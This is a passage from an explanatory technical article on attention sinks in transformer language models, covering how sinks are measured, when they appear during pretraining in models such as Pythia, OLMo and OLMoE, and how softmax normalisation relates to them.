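# How attention sinks emerge during language-model pretraining

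## What is an attention sink, and how is one measured?

An attention sink is a token that draws a large share of attention from many later tokens in a language model, although its content does not call for it. The sink is usually the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Sinks emerge during training, although nothing in the standard design of these models prescribes them. In large models, they can take up most of the attention. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that almost 80% of all attention in a typical prompt to Llama 405B went to the first token.

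The models discussed here are transformers, which read text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks, line breaks) and predict at each position which token comes next. A transformer is a stack of layers, each with several attention heads and a feed-forward network. The feed-forward network processes each position separately, and only the heads carry information from one position to another. Researchers studying how a model uses its context therefore tend to start with the attention maps, so it matters that so much of what those maps show is a sink.

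### Attention heads and the residual stream

At every position $i$ a head takes in a vector and multiplies it by three learned matrices. This gives a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The query works roughly like a search term, the key like a label, and the value is the content that the head passes on. To decide how much position $i$ draws from position $j$, the head takes the dot product of $q_i$ and $k_j$, divides it by the square root of the vectors' dimension $d_h$, and puts all the scores through the softmax function:

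$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_h})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

The $\alpha_{ij}$ are the attention weights, and the head's output $o_i$ is the sum of the values weighted by them. Attention is causal, so each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, and the sums run only over $j \le i$.

Softmax normalisation makes every attention weight positive and forces the weights at each position to sum to one, so a head must always attend to something. The exponential also exaggerates differences between scores. If one of four tokens scores 5 and the other three score 1, the first receives about 95% of the attention.

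The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight on itself is always 1 and no other token influences its vectors. Every later token can attend to it.

Heads and feed-forward networks do not overwrite the vector at a position; they add to it. That running vector is the residual stream. The pseudocode for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), shows the arrangement plainly: the stream starts as a token embedding plus a position embedding, and each layer adds the outputs of its heads and of its feed-forward network. Most current models use a pre-norm block, in which the heads and the feed-forward network read a rescaled copy of the stream $h$ while the stream itself passes through untouched:

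$$o = \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{Norm}(h)), \qquad h' = h + o + \mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{Norm}(h + o))$$

In the Llama models the rescaling step is RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its $d$ coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain $g$:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \frac{h}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{m=1}^{d} h_m^2}} \odot g$$

Because of this step, a head receives only the direction of the stream vector, not its length, which matters a good deal for sinks.

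### From "null attention" to "attention sink"

Researchers observed attention sinks years before they were named. Vig (2019), in *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models*, built a tool to visualize attention and noticed that many heads in GPT-2 put all their attention on the first token. He interpreted this as a null pattern, which a head produces when the linguistic property it responds to is absent from the text, and suggested that models might benefit from a dedicated null position. Two months later, Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, measured the pattern. Over a set of Wikipedia sentences, GPT-2 small directed 57% of its attention to the first token on average, and some heads directed more than 97% there. They called this "null attention" and excluded it from the rest of their analysis as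 uninformative.

In the same month, *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) reported something similar in BERT, a Google model that reads text in both directions at once. BERT's input uses a separator token, SEP, to mark where a passage ends. In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention went to SEP, compared with the roughly 1/64 expected for a token that occurs twice in 128. Heads at SEP put more than 90% of their attention on the SEP tokens themselves, whereas they would attend broadly over the passage if SEP were gathering a summary of it for other heads to read. In one head that links direct objects to their verbs, words other than nouns mostly attended to SEP. Clark and colleagues proposed that attention to SEP is a "no-op", in which a head adds almost nothing because its function does not apply.

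They also tested the idea with gradients, which measure how much the training loss would change if an attention weight changed slightly. From layer 5 on, where attention to SEP becomes high, the gradients for that attention become very small. This is decent evidence for the no-op reading, but it covers only small changes, not what happens if the sink is removed.

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) ran into that case in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* and gave the phenomenon its present name. They wanted chatbots to run on endless text. A model stores the keys and values of past tokens, and the obvious way to save memory is to keep only the most recent ones. With Llama-2-13B and a store of 1,024 tokens, the model broke down as soon as the first tokens dropped out. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better), was 5,158 on a long book. Keeping the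 first four tokens along with the latest 1,020 lowered it to 5.40. The damage varied a lot between models, and Falcon-7B's perplexity rose only from 12 to 18.

When Xiao and colleagues replaced those four tokens with line breaks, perplexity was 5.60, nearly as good as with the original words, so the tokens' position mattered much more than their meaning. The effect of removing the sink is consistent with the small gradients in BERT. The softmax denominator contains a very large term for the sink, and without that term, the attention it held shifts to all the other tokens.

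The substitution test also shows why a definition based on attention weight alone would be too loose. A head that looks up the subject of a sentence may correctly put 90% of its attention on one word. In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore require that a sink token receive very high attention and carry little information.

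### What the sink token looks like inside a trained model

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) compared the first token's vectors in LLaMA3-8B, Meta's open 8-billion-parameter model, with the average of all the others. From about the second block onward, the first token's residual stream has a far larger norm (length) than any other token's. The excess is concentrated in a few coordinates, which researchers call massive activations. But the first token's keys and values are much shorter than other tokens'.

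At first sight the short key is a puzzle. A dot product grows with the length of both vectors, so a short key ought to get low scores. Gu and colleagues resolved it by splitting the score into its factors:

$$q_i \cdot k_1 = \|q_i\| \, \|k_1\| \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. The product of the lengths is indeed comparatively small for the first token. The cosine is so much larger than for other tokens that it more than makes up for this. To take invented numbers: a query of length 10 and an ordinary key of length 10 at a cosine of 0.1 give a score of 10, while the same query and a first-token key of length 4 at a cosine of 0.8 give 32. The sink wins on direction.

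RMSNorm helps explain where the unusual direction comes from. Suppose a stream vector has 4,096 coordinates, all of size 1 except one of size 1,000. Its root mean square is about 15.7. Dividing by this value (and ignoring the gain) reduces the large coordinate to about 64 and each of the others to about 0.06. Any information about the token's identity in the small coordinates is now almost gone, so the key matrix receives nearly the same input whatever the token is. Gu and colleagues describe the resulting first key as lying on a different manifold from the other keys, meaning that it occupies its own region of the key space. Queries at later positions can then align with that region, much as they could with a fixed bias term.

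Because the sink token's value vector is close to zero, a head that puts 90% of its weight on that token writes very little into the residual stream. Clark and colleagues had guessed at this no-op from BERT's attention maps. Gu and colleagues found the same combination of a large residual-stream norm and small keys and values in LLaMA2-7B, GPT2-Large, Mistral-7B and Pythia-1B, though the large norm first appears at different blocks in different models.

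### The sink rate

A large model has hundreds or thousands of heads, and nobody can follow the growth of sinks by looking at that many attention maps. Gu and colleagues therefore reduced them to one number. For each head $h$ in layer $l$ they average the attention that the first token receives, over all $T$ positions that can see it:

$$\alpha_1^{l,h} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} \alpha_{i1}^{l,h}$$

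A head is a sink head if its average attention weight on the first token exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$, set at 0.3. The sink rate is the share of all heads in the model that are sink heads. Suppose a text has four tokens, and a head's weights on the first token from positions one to four are 1, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7. They average 0.70, so the head is a sink head. If 45 of a model's 80 heads are sink heads, the sink rate is 56%. For a token at another position $k$, the calculation is the same, except that the average covers only positions from $k$ on.

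Four tokens are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few for a real measurement. A head with no preference spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it can see. In a four-token text, its weights on the first token are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 0.52, so a threshold of 0.3 would count it as a sink head. Its average falls to 0.07 over 64 tokens and 0.004 over 2,048, which puts the same threshold at about 4 times the average in the first case and about 75 times in the second. Gu and colleagues found that the sink rate in real heads also tends to fall as texts get longer, and falls more steeply when the threshold is stricter. Two sink rates are therefore comparable only at the same text length, which they fixed at $T = 64$.

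The threshold is a convention. Gu and colleagues say they know of no principled way to choose it; they picked 0.3 because it is reasonably strict and not too sensitive to sequence length. Barbero and colleagues adopted the same value, but others use different measures, and the resulting numbers can't be converted into one another. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that the first token in GPT2-Medium receives the most attention in 76% of query-head pairs, and 52% of all attention. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, classifies a head by whether its attention to the first token exceeds 30 times a uniform baseline, which is roughly a tenth of the head's attention on Xu's 256-token sequences. One criterion in the survey by Su and colleagues applies to tokens rather than heads and requires 1,000 times the average attention.

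A cut-off can hide gradual changes during training. If a head's average weight on the first token rises from 0.05 to 0.29, the sink rate stays the same, but a small further increase changes it. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes a version of this problem in Pythia, a family of open models. A test of whether every query gave the first token its highest weight missed heads that were still becoming sinks. The remedy was to compare two stages of training and count a head if its weight on the first token had risen for every query.

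The metric also misses sinks at other positions. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that the text sink in Google's Gemma-4 models is on the marker that opens a conversation turn, just after the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, so a count fixed on the first token can miss it entirely. Hybrid models are harder to measure because many of their layers have no softmax attention and so no weights to average. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that a hybrid can show little attention on sinks merely because three quarters of its layers are left out of the average. A high sink rate can also mislead. Gu and colleagues measured 88% in the hybrid Jamba-v0.1, but that figure covers only the 4 attention layers among its 32.

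### How general sinks are

With the length and the threshold fixed, Gu and colleagues tested what a sink depends on. They fed models ordinary text and then sequences of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. They also compared base models, which have only been pretrained, with chat versions of the same models, which developers have trained further on instructions and answers. The sink rates, in percent, were as follows.

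| Model | Base model, natural text | Base model, random tokens | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.00 | 70.29 | – |
| Mistral-7B | 97.49 | 75.21 | 88.34 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.47 | 90.13 | 92.88 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 91.69 | – | 90.94 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.02 | 91.23 | 98.85 |

When the input is random tokens, which have no grammar or topic, at least 70% of heads in every model tested remain sink heads. This is strong evidence that the meaning of the text does not produce the sink, though the 22-point drop in Mistral-7B suggests that some heads do respond to meaning. The exception is a sequence that repeats a single token, where the sink disappears in the Llama and Mistral models. The kind of text matters even less, since the sink rate hardly changed across the 17 domains of the Pile, a large training corpus that ranges from computer code to court opinions.

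Chat tuning changes the sink rate of the Llama models by less than one percentage point. Gu and colleagues call its overall effect insignificant, which seems to slightly understate the change in Mistral-7B, where the rate fell by nine points. Even in that model, the great majority of sink heads were present before tuning, so pretraining is the right place to look for their origin.

Sinks also appear in very small models, such as Pythia-14M, which has 14 million parameters. Whether they strengthen with size is less clear. Gu and colleagues write in their main text that only the Pythia family shows such a trend, but in an appendix they write that sinks grow with scale within each family they tested. Their figures for LLaMA2 fall slightly, from 92.47% at 7 billion parameters to 91.69% at 13 billion. The presence of sinks in small models makes it easier to study how they arise, because researchers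 can train a small model many times, changing one setting each time.

### Two meanings of "formation"

Papers on attention sinks use "formation", "emergence" and "onset" for two different processes.

One of them happens within a single forward pass, as a trained model processes a text layer by layer. In Llama-2-7B, Xiao and colleagues found that the first two layers attend mostly to recent tokens, and that heavy attention to the initial token appears only in later layers. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) finds that this attention jumps in Llama-2 at the same layer where the norm of the first token's vector rises sharply, and *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) finds that the two also coincide in Qwen3-4B, after layer 7. The "before" in *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) also refers to layers, as the paper looks for warning signs in the hidden states two or three layers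 ahead of the sink.

The other process takes place over training. A model starts pretraining with random weights and no sinks, then develops them after some number of optimizer steps. Researchers study this using checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved at intervals during training. They load each checkpoint as they would a finished model and measure its sink rate. Pythia is popular for this work because its developers published 154 checkpoints for each model size, beginning with the untrained network. Other series start later. The first public checkpoint of OLMo 1B, another open model, comes after 2 billion tokens of training, so outside researchers can't measure its sink rate before that point.

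Studying how sinks emerge during pretraining requires comparing checkpoints, because the layers where sinks appear in a finished model don't show the order in which they formed. A sink that begins at layer 2 of a finished model need not have begun there in training. In the models Xu followed, the first sink heads appeared in middle or later layers, and the shallowest layers that ever had sink heads acquired them later.

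## When during pretraining do sinks appear, and in which layers?

Sinks form early in pretraining, though not at the very start, and keep spreading to more heads long afterward. The most precise timing comes from a small Llama-style model that Gu and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps on text from the Pile, measuring its sink rate during training. The model had 10 layers of 8 heads and about 60 million non-embedding parameters. The first sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The sink rate then kept rising, reaching 18%, or about 15 of the 80 heads, by the end of training.

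Each step used about a million tokens, so the sinks appeared after 1 to 2 billion tokens. Gu and colleagues drew only 5 billion tokens from the Pile, and the model went through them about four times. The first sinks formed well before the end of the first pass, so repeated text can't have caused them.

A sink rate of 18% is far below the 77% to 99% that Gu and colleagues measured in large released models. Part of the gap may be due to their short training run. Most researchers can't afford to repeat longer runs, so the evidence on them comes from models whose developers published checkpoints.

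### Three models with published checkpoints

Xu followed three such models, each with about a billion active parameters. Pythia 1B has 128 heads and was trained on 300 billion tokens. OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, both from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), have 256 heads each and were trained on about 3 trillion and 5 trillion tokens, respectively. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, with 64 small feed-forward networks in each layer instead of one large one. It uses 8 of the 64 for each token, so only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters are active.

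Xu ran each checkpoint on 2,000 sequences of 256 random tokens, in which a pair of tokens A and B occurs once and A appears again at the end. For each head, Xu measured the attention from the last A to six targets, including the first token, the previous token and the earlier A, and compared each with a uniform baseline. A head counts as a sink head if the first token scores highest of the six and gets more than 30 times the baseline. The percentage of heads that met this criterion changed as follows.

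| Tokens seen | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.0 | – | – |
| 6 billion | 10.9 | – | – |
| 20–23 billion | 29.7 | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| 52 billion | – | 0.0 | – |
| 80 billion | 46.1 | – | – |
| 104–117 billion | – | 7.4 | 42.2 |
| 264 billion | – | 70.3 | – |
| 300 billion | 57.8 | – | – |
| 419 billion | – | – | 50.8 |
| 838 billion | – | – | 69.9 |
| 1.4–1.7 trillion | – | 80.9 | 71.5 |
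| 3.0–3.4 trillion | – | 80.9 | 74.2 |
| 5.1 trillion | – | – | 75.8 |

(The Pythia figures at 1 and 21 billion tokens come from adding up Xu's counts for single layers.)

These counts are the most detailed public record of how sinks spread over a long run. However, they come from a single-author preprint with one training run per model, and they don't fully support several of Xu's conclusions. The number of checkpoints is also unclear, since Xu reports ten per model but lists nine for Pythia, nine for OLMo and eight for OLMoE.

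### Gradual or sudden?

Xu describes the rise in Pythia and OLMoE as a gradual ramp and the rise in OLMo as a sharp phase transition, because OLMo's share jumps from 7.4% to 70.3% between two neighbouring checkpoints. Those checkpoints are 70,000 steps and 147 billion tokens apart, so the rise between them could have been gradual. Xu acknowledges that more closely spaced checkpoints could make the transition look either sharper or smoother.

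The contrast also depends on whether the token axis is logarithmic or linear. Per doubling of training tokens, OLMo gained about 54 percentage points in that interval, far more than OLMoE's 16 between 20 and 104 billion tokens or Pythia's 11 between 6 and 21 billion. Per billion tokens, however, OLMo gained only 0.43 points and OLMoE 0.46, while Pythia, whose rise is described as gradual, gained 1.3. A logarithmic axis is a reasonable choice because most changes slow down as training goes on. But a rise that looks sudden on that axis is fast relative to the tokens already seen, and it can still take many billions of tokens.

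The cut-off can make the change look more sudden than it is. If most of OLMo's heads rose slowly together from 25 to 35 times the baseline, the share of sink heads would jump, and the counts alone can't rule this out.

Xu then attributes the difference between OLMo and OLMoE to architecture, reasoning that Ai2 trained both on DCLM, a corpus of filtered web text, so the mixture-of-experts design must smooth the curve. The premise that they shared a corpus looks wrong. According to the *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (Ai2, 2024), Ai2 trained the OLMo models on Dolma, its own corpus, and the July version used an improved edition of Dolma and staged training. An announcement from three months earlier, *OLMo 1.7–7B* (Ai2, 2024), lists Dolma 1.7 as the training data for the related 7B model.

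If the model card is right, OLMo and OLMoE differ in both data and design, so comparing them can't separate the effects of data and design. OLMoE also processed twice as many tokens per step. Xu puts the final gap between the two models at about 10 percentage points, but 80.9 and 75.8 are only 5 points apart.

The other comparison, Pythia against OLMo, is meant to isolate the effect of the data, but it has the same weakness. Pythia follows an older design called GPT-NeoX, while OLMo follows Llama and has twice as many heads per layer. Xu admits in one passage that corpus and architecture vary together across the models, but still treats them as separate effects in the discussion section. The safest reading is Xu's own in the limitations, where the findings are "what these specific runs produced". We don't yet know what caused the differences between the three histories of sinks.

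### Which layers come first

None of the three models had a sink head in the first two layers (0 and 1) at any of Xu's checkpoints. Xiao and colleagues had seen the same pattern in the fully trained Llama-2-7B, and Xu's counts show that it also holds earlier in training. Xu concludes that the architecture prevents sinks in these layers, no matter how much a model is trained.

Barbero and colleagues describe a counterexample, a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends to the BOS token by default. The floor in layer 0 may be due more to the random first tokens in the test input than to transformers in general. All three of Xu's models use rotary position encoding, which gives a head only the distance between two tokens, not their absolute positions. An ordinary token therefore enters layer 0 with the same vector wherever it stands in the text, and when the first token is a random word,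 a head in that layer has almost no way to identify it as the first. A BOS token that always opens the text has its own embedding, which a first-layer head can learn to detect.

Layer 1 is harder to explain this way, because the first token's vector has already passed through a layer in which it could attend only to itself. Xu's explanation is that layer 0 has no sinks and so passes no mixture of tokens to layer 1. This is backwards. Softmax makes attention weights sum to 1, so a head that puts little weight on the first token must put more on other tokens. A layer without sinks therefore has, if anything, more opportunity to mix tokens.

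Xu reports that, above the floor, sinks start in the middle of the network and spread outward.

| Model | First layers with sink heads | Layer nearest the floor to acquire them | Layers that never did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6–8 and 10–14, at 6 billion tokens | 4, at 21 billion | 0–3 |
| OLMo 1B | 3–5, at 117 billion | 2, at 264 billion | 0–1 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 7–10 and 12–13, at 20 billion | 2, at 2.5 trillion | 0–1 |

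In both Pythia and OLMoE, some layers developed sinks later than others. The delay is clearest in OLMoE, where layer 2 had no sink head until about halfway through training, after more than a hundred times as many tokens as the middle layers took. In Pythia, layer 4 started late but then gained sink heads faster than any other layer, going from none of its 8 heads at 6 billion tokens to 7 at 21 billion.

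OLMo doesn't really fit Xu's account. Its first sink heads were in layers 3 to 5 of 16, and by the next checkpoint they were in every layer from 2 to 15, having spread one layer down and ten layers up. By these counts, sinks in OLMo spread mostly upward from near the bottom, which is close to the pattern that Xu says is wrong in every model.

Xu's paper is also inconsistent about when OLMo's first sink head appears. The text places it in layer 4 at 10 billion tokens, but the layer counts show no sink head anywhere in the model at 52 billion. The counts are probably the better guide, because they add up exactly to the percentages that Xu reports for the whole model. The earlier date also conflicts with Xu's claim that sink heads never stop being sinks, since a head that was a sink at 10 billion tokens would have stopped being one by 52 billion.

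*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) measures sinks without a cut-off, by plotting the average attention that the first token receives in each layer. Kim and colleagues trained a 24-layer model with the architecture of Pythia-410M on 15 billion tokens of educational web text, alongside a version with a gate on the attention output that suppresses sinks, and saved 56 checkpoints. In the standard model, attention to the first token rose sharply in the middle-to-late layers and was highest in layers 17 to 21 at the end of training. Its final average over all layers was 0.084 on texts of 512 tokens, about six times what evenly spread attention would give. The paper doesn't give the step at which the rise began.

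Their peak lies deeper in the network than most of the first sink heads in Xu's Pythia 1B, and much deeper than those in OLMo. Finished models also vary. Gu and colleagues mapped the sink heads of released models from six families and found that each had its own distribution, but all had weaker sinks in the early layers. That pattern of weaker early sinks seems to hold generally. Nobody has shown that sinks have a fixed starting layer or always spread in the same direction.

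### Sinks and induction heads

An induction head continues patterns that have already occurred in the text. If "Marie Curie" appeared earlier and "Marie" comes up again, the head attends to the earlier "Curie" and makes the model more likely to predict it. Olsson and colleagues (2022) found that induction heads form in small models during a sudden transition, visible as a bump in the loss curve. Starting from this finding, Xu asked whether sinks form during the same transition.

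Xu found that attention sinks and induction heads don't emerge together, at least in the two Ai2 models. OLMo had three induction heads by 23 billion tokens, but it took 264 billion, about 11 times as many, for half of its heads to become sinks. OLMoE reached the same two points at 20 billion and 419 billion tokens, a factor of 21.

To get these factors, Xu compares when three induction heads had formed, about 1% of the 256 heads in each model, with when 50% of heads had become sinks. If we instead compare when each type first appeared, we can't tell which came first in OLMoE, because it already had nine sink heads at 20 billion tokens, the earliest checkpoint available. In OLMo, induction heads did come first, with three of them and no sinks at 23 billion tokens. But given the spacing of the checkpoints, the true gap between the two onsets could be anything from a factor of about 2 to about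 12.

In Pythia, sink heads and induction heads are both absent at 1 billion tokens and present at 6 billion. Xu writes that separating the two in time would require finer checkpoints. Pythia's developers saved one every 1,000 steps, and Xu used the one from step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens, in a calibration table. By then, some head was attending to the induction target at 125 times the baseline, well past Xu's threshold of 50 for an induction head. The paper doesn't report a sink count for that step, so it doesn't show whether sinks had also appeared.

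Xu's way of measuring attention could also make induction heads and sink heads look more distinct than they are. Xu measures attention only from the final A, the one position in the sequence where an induction head has a pattern to complete. At other positions, the same head may well attend mostly to the first token, much as Vig suggested GPT-2 heads do when the linguistic property they track is absent. Xu's procedure would still count it as an induction head and not as a sink head.

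Data from all three models support the conclusion that sinks take far longer to finish spreading than induction heads do. The number of induction heads levelled off at three to six within the first 6 to 25 billion tokens, while the share of sink heads in OLMoE was still rising slowly after 3 trillion.

### Whether heads stay sinks

Different heads perform induction at different points in training, even when the number of induction heads is stable. In each of Xu's models, only about a third of the heads in either the first set of induction heads or the final set were in both. In OLMo this was because new heads joined, but in the other two models strong early heads also lost the pattern. One OLMoE head's attention to the induction target fell from 165 times the baseline at the first checkpoint to 3 times by the end.

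All three heads that stopped performing induction in Pythia became sinks, as did one in OLMoE. Removing these heads at the final checkpoint barely changed the models' induction performance. Sinks therefore spread partly to heads that previously had another function, as well as to heads that never had one.

Between the first checkpoint with sinks and the last, the number of heads that met Xu's threshold for attention to the first token grew from 7 to 63 in Pythia, from 11 to 202 in OLMo and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE. None of these heads later fell below the threshold, and this held for every threshold Xu used.

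In the layer counts for OLMo, however, all 16 heads of layer 11 are sinks at 264 billion tokens and only 15 are at the end, so at least one head lost the label. This is probably because the persistence check includes every head with enough attention on the first token, while the layer counts include a head only if the first token is its strongest target. A head could therefore start attending more strongly to another target and drop out of the layer counts, while still giving the first token enough attention to pass the persistence check.

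With so few checkpoints, a head could also have stopped being a sink and started again between checkpoints. Still, the contrast with induction heads is large and comes from the same checkpoints and the same kind of screen, so coarse sampling is unlikely to explain all of it.

### Why onset dates are hard to compare

The threshold matters even within one run. In Pythia, the share of heads that are sinks first reaches 10% at the 6-billion-token checkpoint, 30% at 80 billion and 50% at 300 billion, so the choice of milestone can change the date of "sink formation" by a factor of 50. In OLMo, because of the jump, the 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% milestones all fall on the same checkpoint. The cut-off for single heads also matters. A head that gives the first token 20% of its attention on a 256-token sequence easily meets Xu's criterion for a sink head but falls short of the 0.3 that Gu and colleagues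 require.

Heads also begin to change before they cross any such line. Xu tracked how varied each head's output is across the 2,000 test sequences, using a quantity called the participation ratio:

$$PR = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

Here the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the matrix that has one row for each of the head's outputs. A head that always writes in the same direction has a ratio of 1, and one that spreads its output evenly over 20 directions has a ratio of 20. Xu plotted one sink head per model, and in these heads the ratio rose two to four checkpoints before the head counted as a sink. The ratio also rises in other kinds of specialised heads, so it can't predict which heads will become sinks. The early rise suggests that heads cross the sink threshold late in a longer process.

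The measured strength of a sink also depends on the test text. Gu and colleagues used natural text of 64 tokens with no BOS token, and Xu used random tokens. Kim and colleagues tried several inputs on finished models and got quite different results. In one of their standard models, the first position received 13% of the attention when the text began with an ordinary token and 20% when it began with the end-of-text marker. In another, doubling the length of the text from about 4,000 to 8,000 tokens cut the first token's share from 1.5% to 0.8%. Neither change affects the weights, so if a researcher altered the input partway through a series of checkpoints, a sink could seem to strengthen or fade when it had not.

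The appearance of sinks can only be dated to an interval between checkpoints. By each study's criteria, sinks first appeared between 1 and 2 billion tokens in the small model of Gu and colleagues, between 1 and 6 billion in Pythia 1B, between 52 and 117 billion in OLMo 1B, and before 20 billion in OLMoE. The first two intervals overlap, so those models may well have acquired sinks at about the same time. OLMo 1B took at least eight times as many tokens as either, which is too large a difference for checkpoint spacing to explain. Different test inputs can't explain the difference between OLMo and Pythia either, because Xu tested both in the same way.

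The number of tokens in a training step varies between runs. It is about 1 million in the run of Gu and colleagues, 2.1 million in Pythia and OLMo, and 4.2 million in OLMoE, so step 5,000 comes after 5 billion tokens in the first case, 10 billion in the next two and 21 billion in the last. Converting steps to tokens makes the runs easier to line up but doesn't make them equivalent, because each step is also one update of the weights, and a model trained with larger batches gets fewer updates from the same text. Fractions of a run are no better for comparison. The first sinks appeared 5% to 10% of the way through the run of Gu and colleagues and within the first 2% of Pythia's, mostly because Pythia's run was 15 times longer in tokens.

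Existing checkpoints could date the appearance of sinks more precisely. Pythia has checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000, inside the interval in which its sinks appeared, but Xu gives no sink count for either. For a newer model, Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 2 1B Early Training Checkpoints* describes checkpoints saved frequently early in training, which would allow a much finer record than Xu's. Kim and colleagues' measure, average attention to the first token, doesn't rely on a cut-off, so applying it to each of these checkpoints would show whether the rise is sudden.

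## Does softmax normalisation cause sinks?

Softmax normalisation seems to be one cause of sinks. Almost no sinks form in the models that researchers have pretrained without it. But sinks are also largely absent from models that keep softmax and have another way to switch an attention head off, so normalisation alone isn't enough to produce them.

### The sum-to-one argument

A head that links direct objects to their verbs has no relevant word to attend to when the current word is a comma, but because softmax makes its weights sum to one, it still has to attend to something. Its output will be near zero only if the values it reads are near zero or cancel out. The simplest solution is for the head to put its attention on a single token with a near-zero value. Su and colleagues describe this as a widely discussed explanation of sinks, and it would explain why heads need the no-op that Clark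 and colleagues had proposed for BERT.

We can work out how strongly a head has to favour the sink. Call the score that enters the softmax a logit. If $n$ other keys all have a logit of 0, the sink receives a share $p$ of the attention when its own logit is

$$s = \ln\left(n \cdot \frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

To receive 90% of the attention, a sink competing with 63 other keys of equal logit needs a logit about 6.3 above theirs. With 2,047 other keys, it needs a gap of about 9.8. The required gap grows logarithmically, so making a text 32 times as long raises it by only 3.5, and a head can easily maintain a sink over long texts.

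The same head can still respond to a relevant token, with the sink's logit acting as a threshold that the token's logit has to exceed. If one of the 63 ordinary keys matches the query and its logit rises from 0 to 10, that token gets 97% of the attention and the sink's share falls from 90% to 2.5%.

The argument has a gap, because a head with no relevant token to attend to could also spread its attention evenly. If 2,047 values of length 1 pointed in random directions, their average would have a length of about 0.02, which is close to zero. In practice, averaging works less well, because any component the values share would remain and there are few tokens to average early in a text. A near-zero value is therefore clearly useful to a softmax head, but the argument doesn't establish how much worse a model would be without one.

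### A proof for one simple task

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves the claim in its title for an artificial task. Each sequence starts with a BOS token and contains one trigger token, and every token except BOS carries random numbers. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens after BOS, up to and including the trigger. Everywhere else it must output zero. The task imitates heads such as one in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to BOS.

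The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that at some non-trigger position the head puts noticeable weight on an ordinary token. The head's output there must be zero, so the value matrix has to map that token to almost zero. The same must hold for a range of possible tokens, including two that differ in only one number. When each of these two is placed before a trigger, the correct averages differ, but the value matrix has erased the difference, so the model gets at least one of them wrong. BOS is the only token the head can safely erase, because the average leaves it out. As the error approaches zero, the weight on BOS must therefore approach one at every non-trigger position.

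Ran-Milo also shows that the task doesn't require a sink if the attention weights don't have to sum to one. ReLU attention sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by the number of positions after BOS, so all of a head's weights can be zero at once. A single layer of ReLU attention can solve the task perfectly with no attention on BOS. As the theory predicts, trained softmax models put nearly all their weight on BOS when there was no trigger, while trained ReLU models put almost none there.

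It is less certain how far this applies to language models. Ran-Milo measures error by the worst case over all inputs and positions, and the proof relies on short prefixes, where there is little to average. Language-model training minimises an average loss, which a little noise in the residual stream may barely increase. The theorem shows that a softmax head needs a sink to switch off exactly, but the heads of a language model may not need to switch off exactly. The result for several layers is also weaker, since it guarantees only that at least one layer has a strong sink at some non-trigger position.

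According to Ran-Milo, the proof also holds for any attention mechanism in which the weights sum to at least some positive constant and adding another key never increases the weight on an existing one. It therefore doesn't depend on softmax's exponential function or on the weights summing to exactly one.

### Pretraining without normalisation

Gu and colleagues tested the explanation on real text by pretraining their small Llama-style model with different attention functions. They wrote a head's output in a general form:

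$$o_i = \frac{1}{Z_i} \sum_{j \le i} \mathrm{sim}(q_i, k_j)\, v_j$$

In softmax attention, the similarity function is an exponential and $Z_i$ is the sum of the similarities. Setting $Z_i = 1$ removes the normalisation, but the exponential then tends to explode, so it was replaced with functions that grow more slowly. One was the sigmoid, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which lies between 0 and 1. Another was ELU plus one, which is also always positive but grows linearly for positive inputs.

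| Similarity function | Normalised | Sink rate (%) | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (softmax) | yes | 18.18 | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | no | 0.44* | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid | yes | 30.24 | 3.74 |
| ELU plus one | no | 0.80* | 3.69 |
| Plain dot product | no | 0.00* | 3.99 |
| Dot product after a small network (MLP) | no | 0.74* | 3.91 |
| Dot product after a small network (MLP) | yes | 0.19* | 3.85 |

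(An asterisk marks a rate based on proxy scores, explained below.)

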